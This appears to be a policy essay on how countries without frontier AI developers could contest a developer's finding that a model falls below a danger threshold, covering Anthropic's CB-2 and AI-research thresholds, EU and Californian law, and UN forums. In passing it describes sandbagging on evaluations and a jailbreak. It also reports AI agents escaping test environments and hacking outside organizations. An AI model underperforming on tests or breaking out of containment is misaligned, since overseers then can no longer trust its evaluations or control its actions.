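# How affected states could contest findings that a frontier AI model is below a danger threshold

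## Threshold findings and the states that have no part in them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The developer usually tests such a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, before releasing it. The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which the developer or a regulator requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A below-threshold finding is the developer's formal conclusion that the model falls short of that level.

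Only a few countries have companies that make findings that a frontier AI model is below a danger threshold. The host state, which has jurisdiction over the developer, can press the company or block a release. An affected state, meaning one that develops no frontier models but could be harmed by a model from elsewhere, can usually do neither, even though a pathogen could cross its border as easily as any other. It has no procedure for disputing a finding. Other fields have roughly similar procedures. People harmed by a World Bank project can complain to the bank's Inspection Panel, and members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) litigate over whether the science behind a food safety rule is good enough. Whether anything similar could work for AI depends a good deal on what a below-threshold finding consists of and how much of it anyone outside the company can see.

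### How a developer reaches a finding

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The lower one, CB-1, concerns existing weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 assessment, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training (such as an undergraduate science degree) to make or obtain such a weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the technical report that accompanied that model, describes CB-2 as the point where a model functionally replaces rare expert talent, which Anthropic regards as the limiting factor in developing a novel weapon.

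That last clause is a threat model, a theory of how the harm would come about, and every finding starts from one. Here the theory is that the bottleneck is a shortage of highly skilled people. If it is wrong, and a middling team could succeed through trial and error with a model's help, then a model could stay below CB-2 and still be dangerous. There is no settled way to check such a theory. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the state of the art, even though developers are already expected to assess these risks under European and Californian rules. Nuclear engineers can more or less list the ways a reactor fails, but nobody can do the same for a general-purpose model because its users can put it to so many different uses.

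Next come the tests. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covered a fair range of them: trials of how much the model helps people plan to acquire a bioweapon, long virology tasks, questions about bioweapons, attempts to get around the screening of DNA orders, and red-teaming, in which experts probe the model for dangerous help. The evaluators also have to draw out the model's full ability, which the field calls elicitation. In practice that means switching off the model's refusals, giving it tools and time, and trying more than one approach, since a test that runs into a refusal measures the safeguard and leaves the ability unknown. Even a careful effort can fall short. Users may later build better software around the model, and a model might deliberately underperform, a behavior known as sandbagging. (A run of failed attempts is also weak statistical evidence that a model cannot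 succeed.)

Someone at the company then approves the conclusion, and the company publishes all or part of it. Anthropic issues a system card with each major model and has also published two longer risk reports in 2026.

The most systematic evidence on how far outsiders can check any of this comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), which scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The low scores matter most where a challenger would want to start. Under the criteria, a company should state how much risk it will accept and then use a risk model to show that its thresholds keep the danger below that level. No company reached 25% on stating the risk it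 would accept. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, and it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Stelling and colleagues concluded that outsiders have little basis for judging whether the companies' practices are adequate.

The scores were based on documents, which may understate what companies do in practice, and at least one company, Anthropic, has since revised its policy. But a foreign government would also have to start from the documents.

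A developer can always reverse its own finding, and in the United States the federal government can overrule it, though it has no regular process for doing so. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, described a voluntary system in which companies may submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body with a budget of $15 million, and may stop whenever they like. Yet on June 12, 2026, the government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide. According to Sexton, it did so without a systematic evaluation, after another company found a jailbreak, a way around the model's guardrails, and alerted officials. A company with the right contacts was therefore able to prompt the host state to act, but an affected state has no comparable way to do so.

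### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the higher biology threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not crossed CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

Earlier findings in the same series were already close calls. When Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 in June, it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic again placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, "with some uncertainty."

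Anthropic had also reworded the threshold by late May, shortly before the first of these findings. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks company policies, records the revision. The earlier text described help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The later text requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, and it may have been one, but on its face the new wording is harder to meet, because a model can help a competent team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. Anthropic's statements about Mythos 5 and well-resourced attackers come uncomfortably close to the old description. An affected state contesting the finding would therefore have to decide whether to dispute the test result or the threshold, both of which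 the developer controls.

The evidence is also hard for outsiders to reexamine. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 finding, found that most of the evidence came from red-teaming by experts and non-experts, in which the model failed to show strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. These are probably the right qualities to look for, given the threat model. But the finding therefore depends on what particular people thought of certain conversations, which a reader of the system card cannot rerun like an automated test.

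A model found to be below a threshold may still be released with safeguards. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic introduced protections against novel weapons for the Mythos 5 generation even though it judged that CB-2 had not been crossed. It gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos models and sells the same underlying capabilities more widely as Fable, with safeguards on. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page acknowledges that abilities at this level in biology and cybersecurity are advanced enough to be misused. The harm from a mistaken finding therefore depends on how far the safeguards in place fall short of those CB-2 would have required, a gap that could be large or close to nothing. Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed that summer that it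 had missed a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen what a model is asked and answers, for eleven months.

### The dispute over AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's policy has another threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. The worry is that if models help build their successors, new abilities could arrive faster than anyone can test for them. As Cotra (2026) paraphrases the rule in force since July, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a developer meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and AI automation is a plausible cause.

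The argument over this threshold lasted most of 2026 and was mainly between Anthropic and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other criticisms, METR said the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and did not address the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

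The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. It kept the company's rating of the risk from automated research at "low," but with less confidence than before, because models had by then maxed out the company's best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarized the report as finding that AI was making research at the company significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed.

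METR had also read a private version. The dispute centers on how the two versions differ, and Brinsa compares them in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

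The reviewers accepted the company's view of the danger but questioned its finding about the threshold. A complaint procedure would have to treat these as separate questions.

On the same day, METR published a longer study of its own. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic had invited the group in and supplied internal data for about eleven weeks. Most of the team concluded that by October the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, the team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, and other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Both ranges extend above and below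 the threshold of two. Evidence like this cannot establish which side of the threshold a company is on, so the outcome depends on a rule about who gets the benefit of the doubt.

Readers could not go much further than that, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR had seen metrics on training runs, figures for computing power, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. This is a serious concern, since publishing them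 could add to the risk that acceleration poses. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

METR was free to state its main conclusions and to flag where a redaction mattered. Not every reviewer has had that freedom. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR under older terms, which allowed Anthropic to veto publication, though Anthropic made no redactions.

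On November 10, five days after METR's two publications, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing. It had told investors shortly before that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it based the determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the declaration, the company had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the declaration concerns the direction of the company's research and the system card concerns a single model. It is unclear whether METR's work prompted the change. The rule's phrase "observe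 or expect" would have allowed Anthropic to make the same declaration without METR's work.

A foreign ministry that read only the public report in August would have learned that the speed-up was below two. It would have had little to object to, because the sentence that might have prompted an objection was in the version it could not see.

### Two kinds of error and who pays for them

In a threshold finding, a developer can mistake a dangerous model for a safe one, or the reverse. The two errors harm different people, which is the main argument for giving affected states a say.

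A developer and an affected state could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether to release it without extra safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, that the safeguards cost 1 unit, that a catastrophe would cause losses of 1,000 units, and that *p* is the chance that the model causes the catastrophe if it is released without them. For the world as a whole, the safeguards are worth having once *p* × 1,000 exceeds 1, or *p* exceeds 0.1%. A developer that paid the entire cost of the safeguards, would suffer 2% of the harm, and counted only its own losses would wait until *p* × 20 exceeded 1, or *p* exceeded 5%. An affected state that would suffer 10% of the harm and pay 1% of the cost would want the safeguards once *p* exceeded 0.01%.

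Real developers also consider their reputations and legal liability, and many of their staff worry about exactly these harms. Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant level, and it did something similar with Mythos 5. The arithmetic shows the direction of the incentive but does not show that any particular finding is wrong.

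Wrongly finding that a model is above the threshold can also harm people abroad. When the US government suspended Fable 5, users everywhere lost access, including those in countries that had no part in the decision. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed, so it is hard to say whether the order was a false alarm, but it shows the harm a false alarm would do. A country that cannot build a frontier model has no domestic substitute if another government cuts off access to a foreign one. Such a country benefits from accurate findings, which will sometimes be less strict.

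A state is affected if it is exposed to a model's risks but has no control over the finding, whether the state is rich or poor. New Zealand and Norway are rich, but they develop no frontier models and would have no more say than Malawi over a finding made in San Francisco. Income does affect how well a state could cope with an epidemic, and whether it could pay for the biologists and computer scientists that a serious complaint would need. But a procedure open only to developing countries would exclude New Zealand and include China, which has long described itself as a developing country and is home to several of the world's leading AI developers.

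## Where an affected state can turn today

Any government can write to Anthropic or the US State Department to dispute a finding, but no procedure obliges anyone to examine the objection and answer it. The European Union comes closest to offering one. Its 2024 AI Act lets the European Commission (the EU's executive) test frontier models, fine the companies behind them and keep a model off the European market. Most of the EU's 27 members develop no frontier models, so they are affected states that have gained some power over foreign developers by pooling their markets. A single member state may be able to trigger only some of that power.

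### Contesting a low-risk finding under the EU AI Act

The Act sets extra duties for the most advanced general-purpose models, which it classes as models "with systemic risk." The provider, the company that develops such a model and puts it on the market, must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the criteria for the class. In the same notification, it may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if its arguments are too weak, the Commission rejects them and the model stays in the class. The Commission can also put a model in the class on its own initiative. The provider can then ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

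EU law has a formal way to contest a judgment about how dangerous a model is, but only the provider can use it, and only to argue that the model is less dangerous than the Commission thinks. Article 52 gives no one the right to argue that a model is more dangerous.

With a model like Claude Mythos 5.2, an affected state would usually be objecting to the company's conclusion that the model falls below a particular danger level, such as CB-2. It would rarely dispute that the model belongs in the class, since a model that advanced almost certainly does. In EU terms, the state would be arguing that the provider had failed in its duty under Article 55 to assess and reduce risk. Articles 53 to 55 contain the main obligations of model developers.

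Under *Article 85*, any person or organization with grounds to suspect an infringement of the Act can complain to a national regulator, but the European Commission's online form, the *AI Act complaints tool*, excludes alleged breaches of Articles 53 to 55. Those go through a separate channel, which the Commission describes in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Only downstream providers can use it, meaning businesses that build an AI system on someone else's model, such as a company selling a medical chatbot that runs on Claude. They have to explain why they qualify, give reasons for the complaint and supply enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach.

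The restriction makes sense for much of what the three articles cover, because downstream businesses depend on the developer for technical documentation and soon notice when it is missing. It works badly for biological weapons. A chatbot company has no special knowledge of virology, buys its model from the developer it would be accusing, and would probably lose money if the complaint succeeded.

A government might get around this by contesting the developer's finding through one of its own agencies. The definition of a provider, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes public authorities and agencies, so a health ministry that built its own system on a frontier model might count as a downstream provider. This is only an inference from the definition. The system would probably also have to be in use in the EU, so this route would help a member state such as Estonia more than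 a country outside the EU such as Malawi.

Even an eligible complainant has few rights under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the procedural rules the Commission adopted for these cases in July. If a downstream provider's complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the provider's views before closing the case. The company under investigation has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The provisions on access to the file cover only that company. It can see the documents behind the findings, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally read the whole file without redactions.

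Independent scientists are in a better position than governments. The Act provides for a scientific panel, and the European Commission has recruited 60 experts to it, according to its *AI Scientific Panel* page. They took up their posts on June 1, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Under *Article 90*, in the European Commission's edition, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk "at Union level" or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission may then investigate but does not have to.

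A government could try to persuade the panel but could not instruct it. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which set up the panel, members serve in a personal capacity, and a majority must support an alert. A third of the members must back any request that the European Commission demand information from a developer. If three members ask, the chair can have the panel's secretariat organize a hearing with outside parties, which is probably the best opening for a foreign health ministry with evidence to present. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which leaves at most 12 of the 60 seats for the rest of the world. The risk must also exist at Union level. An epidemic that began in West Africa could well reach Europe, but it would be hard to base an alert on a danger likely to stay in West Africa.

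EU governments have a few further options. *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (online copy at Springlex) gives the Commission alone the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. National market regulators can ask the Commission to act, and can ask the scientific panel for help with their own enforcement work. Under the EU's treaties, a member state can also ask the Court of Justice to annul a binding Commission decision without showing any special injury. If the Commission formally accepted a provider's argument that its model posed no systemic risk, Estonia could probably challenge that decision in court. Its case would be much weaker if the Commission merely declined to investigate, because under the Act the Commission "may" evaluate a model but doesn't have to.

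No state, inside or outside the EU, has a right to a ruling on a developer's below-threshold finding. An EU member state can make a request to a body with the power to act on it, while a state outside the EU, such as Malawi, can only send that body a letter.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting a board of member states' representatives, and can appoint independent experts to do the work. The European Commission's procedural rules allow it to ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have. If the evaluation raises serious concern, Article 93 allows the Commission to request mitigation measures or ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also block a model temporarily before opening formal proceedings if the matter is urgent and there is a prima facie case of infringement. Fines run up to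 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

These powers date only from August 2, 2026. The European Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues," in which officials and developers go over the developers' practices, and to use the formal powers only when talking is not enough. Dialogue may well be the quickest way to improve a company's testing, but an affected state takes no part in it, so the state could learn that the Commission had looked into a finding only if the Commission or the developer chose to tell it.

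### The EU's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first real test of the Commission's powers concerns escaped AI agents. In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude hacked three organizations. On October 14, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating.

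By early December the inquiry was still informal. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent both companies requests for information and was assessing their replies.

Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that lawyers disagree about whether the Act reaches this far. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The disagreement also affects threshold findings, because developers usually make them during testing. If the exemption is read broadly, the Commission could not question a finding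 until the model was on the European market, and could never question one about a model the company kept for its own use.

These inquiries began when the companies disclosed the breaches and the Commission followed up. No affected state started them. According to Stanciuc, the Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether the agents had hit any organization based in the EU. That is a natural question for a regulator that exists to protect EU interests. If every victim had been in Nairobi, Kenya would have had to hope that the Commission decided to investigate anyway.

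### California's law and its suit against OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California law applies to them directly. In 2025, the state passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, the state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the means to check. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

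Large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, and must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which is the provision closest to a below-threshold finding. It has an exception for statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A close call like the one on Mythos 5 would almost certainly fall within the exception. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which stop at $1 million per violation. A foreign government could send its evidence to the attorney general and ask for action, on the same footing as anyone else who writes in. (Members of the public can also report safety incidents, but a disputed finding is not an incident.)

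On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A lawsuit has a major advantage over a letter because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents. But California sued over an attack that had already happened, while a state contesting a below-threshold finding would be trying to prevent a harm that might never occur. American courts generally require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury or the imminent threat of one, and the possibility that a model is more dangerous than its developer believes falls far short of that requirement.

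### Diplomatic requests and the United Nations

A state with a grievance against another usually raises it through an embassy. An affected state could ask Washington to have a model retested, and could cite the general duty of states to prevent harm across borders. The US government might agree. A company's tip was enough to get Fable 5 suspended, so a warning from a close ally with good scientists could presumably have some effect. But a diplomatic request would not entitle the state to a reasoned reply, and its chances of success would depend on how much Washington values its goodwill.

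A government can also bargain as a customer. At a summit in Bridgetown in November 2026, an interviewer asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Mottley said yes, and that it had to be a condition of the sale. Such a switch could protect Barbados from a faulty system in its own banks or hospitals, but not from a pathogen that somebody designed in another country with the same model. Barbados is also too small a customer to put much pressure on a supplier.

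The Security Council is the only UN body that can bind states on matters of peace and security. Under the UN Charter, any member state can bring it a situation that might lead to international friction, and the Council can investigate. It has already taken up AI, at a meeting on September 23, 2026, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attended. Putting an item on the agenda is a procedural decision, which needs nine of the fifteen votes and cannot be vetoed, so an affected state with enough support might get a public debate about a finding. It could hardly get an order to retest the model, because the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, can each veto any substantive decision. The General Assembly, where every state has a vote and none has a veto, can only make recommendations.

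The UN also has a scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members assess published research on the technology's risks and benefits. It has no authority to test a particular model or demand a company's records, so it would be working from the same redacted reports as everyone else. Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, led the safety discussions at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they complained that the scientists and negotiators work on separate tracks with no structured way to talk to each other, and called for a formal channel from the panel into the negotiations before the next session in May 2027. That would improve the science behind any future rules, but a state with doubts about a particular model would still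 have nowhere to take them.

### What governments asked for in late 2026

Several groups of governments asked for new arrangements in the autumn. Finland and Norway made the most ambitious request on September 21. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the Finnish president's website, asks companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks. It asks governments to share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region can get trusted evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed."

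Twenty-two leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission, backed the Call at its launch. Most were European, but they included leaders from Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not back it. By October, more than 30 countries had done so, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026).

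The phrase about thresholds is the nearest that any of these initiatives comes to the problem of disputed findings, and it has a gap in the middle. Nothing in the Call settles who decides that a model has crossed a threshold. If the answer is the developer, as it is now, then the new institution would convene states only after the developer had reached the alarming conclusion itself. A mistaken below-threshold finding would produce no meeting at all. The institution's power to "enable verification" might fill the gap, if verification included checking negative findings, but the Call leaves that open. (It is a one-page appeal, so it would be unfair to expect much detail. Some draft AI treaties go further and provide for inspections.)

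Nine governments and nine companies signed a longer text in November, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign. Two weeks later the French president, Emmanuel Macron, put the total at 18 leaders of states and 11 from AI companies, apparently for the same text. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they can sell in a market.

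The Declaration would be of some use to a state preparing a complaint. Its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository, which could hold test protocols and risk assessments. They also recognized a need for clear legal responsibility when large-scale harm crosses borders. But the Declaration contains nothing about capability thresholds. It leaves oversight to "competent national authorities" without specifying which country's authorities those are when a model from one country causes harm in another. The developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, like the one under which Anthropic redacted METR's study.

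The Bridgetown summit, which Barbados and the UN hosted on November 23, was the one event in the series where an affected state set the agenda. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on member states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he wanted the framework within a year. The summit's Call to Action was mostly about money and equipment. It urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South, and participants proposed regional pools of the chips that AI runs on. This capacity matters because a state without trained evaluators would struggle to say what was wrong with a finding. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the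 Geneva dialogue had never taken part in any discussion of AI.

On November 30 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that the UK would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact." The Prime Minister's Office listed its subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but New Zealand, Norway and Barbados are not members, and Malawi is represented only through the African Union. As outlined so far, the Compact is no clearer than the other initiatives about who judges whether a model is over a threshold.

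Finlay and Bogantes Zamora came closer than any of the governments, arguing that companies should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. The developer would then no longer control the test or the threshold, which would address the worry about Anthropic's rewording of CB-2. It would still be unclear what a state could do if it thought the independent tester had made a mistake.

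### Affected states that want something else

Not all countries without frontier developers want stricter control of the countries that have them. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from 11 governments during the General Assembly's opening weeks in September. Türkiye wanted a UN convention on AI, Barbados said that every state should have had the chance to shape the rules, and South Africa asked for an African role in writing them. But the most common request was for access to the technology. In the passages that Jahangir and Hendrix quoted, no government asked for a way to contest a developer's finding.

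Pakistan's position is the most awkward one for a complaint procedure, because it is sympathetic. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." The suspension of Fable 5 showed how this could happen, and a complaint procedure could have the same effect. If a rich state with good laboratories persuaded a reviewer that a model was over a threshold, hospitals and software firms in Lahore might lose the model too, without Pakistan having had any say. This seems to be a reason to let other states be heard when one of them complains, and to take some care over what follows from a successful complaint. It is a weaker reason to have no procedure at all, because the developer and the host state would then be the gatekeepers.

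Nigeria and Argentina object to the starting point. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," and stressed what AI could do for health, schools and farming. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate preemptively and argued that government control over innovation gives some people the power to limit what everyone else can create. A capability threshold can fairly be called preemptive regulation, because it requires safeguards before anyone has been hurt. The reply is that waiting for evidence of harm works tolerably well for most products but very badly for pathogens. That reply is strongest for biological weapons and similar dangers, and it does little to justify a general right to object to any new model. A government that shares Milei's view would therefore have reason to insist that the right be narrow.

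India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, spoke of each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem with its own models. A country that expects to build frontier models one day has to weigh the protection a review procedure would give it now against the scrutiny it would face later.

Komaitis raises a different objection. He supports the Finnish and Norwegian demands for testing and independent evaluation but doubts the wisdom of a single international body. His example is the internet, which no single organization runs. One body develops technical standards, regional registries hand out addresses, and another body coordinates domain names. When the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, the response was at first chaotic. Later, many incident-response teams worked close to the networks they protected and, from 1990, shared what they knew through a forum, and this approach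 succeeded. Komaitis would like AI evaluation to develop the same way, with national and regional institutes whose results are comparable, so that a test in Nairobi carries the same weight as one in London.

A network of institutes is less likely than a single institute to have a blind spot or to fall under the influence of one developer or government. A researcher in Nairobi may also notice problems with local languages or public services that researchers in California might not think to look for. Part of the network already exists, because several governments have set up AI safety and security institutes.

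The analogy is weakest on access. An incident-response team in 1990 could examine its own network without permission, whereas an evaluator in Nairobi can examine a frontier model's internals only if the developer agrees or a law compels it. Komaitis recognizes that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was, and asks for accredited institutes with controlled access to models. But somebody has to decide which institutes qualify, what a developer must show them, and what happens when evaluators in London find that a model is below a threshold and evaluators in Nairobi find that it is above. A network could give affected states the expertise to find an error in a developer's reasoning, but they would still need a body required to take their complaint to get the error corrected.

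## Choosing the question a reviewer must answer

Suppose Norway thought Anthropic was wrong to place Claude Mythos 5.2 below the CB-2 threshold, and a review body had agreed to hear its complaint. Norway could ask the body to decide whether Anthropic followed its own procedure, whether the company's evidence can support the finding, whether the finding is correct, or whether the threshold is set at the right level. Each question calls for different evidence and reviewers, and the United States, as the host state, would resist some far more than others.

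### Four ways to frame a complaint

In a compliance review, the reviewer decides only whether the decision-maker followed its own rules, as the World Bank's Inspection Panel does. The reviewer would compare Anthropic's records with its Responsible Scaling Policy to check whether the company ran the tests it had promised, whether the right people approved the result and whether the company published what it said it would. An auditor could probably do most of this in a few weeks without using the model. The developer would have little basis for calling the standard unfair, because it wrote the policy.

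But a developer that writes its own rules can write ones that are hard to break. Many published policies are already vague, and a company that lost a compliance case could make the next version vaguer. A team can also follow every step of a sound procedure and still miss what a model can do.

In a reasonableness review, the reviewer decides whether the evidence and reasoning can support the finding. WTO panels review food safety science in a similar way. METR did this informally when it criticized the reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report but left open whether the conclusion was true. The reviewer has to see the evidence but doesn't have to run new tests, and can catch a skipped step, an inconvenient result that the developer ignored, or a conclusion stronger than the data support.

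Reasonableness review handles close calls poorly, however. METR's later estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic fell on both sides of the threshold, so a company could reasonably have reported a result above or below it. An affected state is most likely to complain about a finding this close, and under reasonableness review the state would probably lose.

In merits review, the reviewer decides whether the finding is correct and may replace it. Only this kind of review could reliably uncover an ability that the developer's tests had missed. If the model had deliberately underperformed, or the evaluators had not tried hard enough to draw out its abilities, the test report could look reasonable and an auditor could find that the developer had followed every required step, so someone would have to test the model again to find the error.

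A second evaluation may be no better than the first. Outside evaluators usually have less time with a model than its developers do. Where a finding rests on experts' impressions, as it did for Mythos 5.1, a new group might form different impressions without either group having made a mistake. Retesting also increases the number of people who know how to get weapons advice out of a model.

Experiments can't settle where the CB-2 threshold should be, because a developer and an affected state can agree on every fact and still want safeguards at different levels of risk. A panel of virologists has no special authority over that disagreement. But if reviewers must accept the threshold as given, a developer can defeat a complaint by changing it, and Anthropic reworded CB-2 shortly before finding that Mythos 5 was below it. It might be enough for reviewers to ask whether the threshold changed shortly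 before the finding, whether the developer explained the change, and whether the model would have exceeded the threshold as previously worded. They could answer these questions without deciding how much risk the world should accept.

### What a host state might accept

No host state has yet had to choose between these questions for AI, so we can only guess which it would prefer. Compliance review would probably be the easiest to accept, because it discloses little and does not reopen any judgment about danger. Reasonableness review might be the next easiest, as long as the reviewer could only send a finding back for more work. Officials in Washington would see merits review as a foreign veto over an American product and a challenge to the threshold as foreigners writing American law.

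What a government will accept also depends on what happens if it loses. European governments have agreed to a treaty that lets outside experts decide a question of scientific fact against them, but under that treaty the losing government mostly just has to share information and talk.

### The Espoo inquiry commission

The treaty is the Espoo Convention of 1991, administered by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The current text is in UNECE's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017). A state planning a refinery, a large dam or another project on the treaty's list must notify its neighbors, share its environmental assessment and consult them before the final decision. These duties apply only if the project is likely to cause significant harm across the border, and the state planning the project judges that first.

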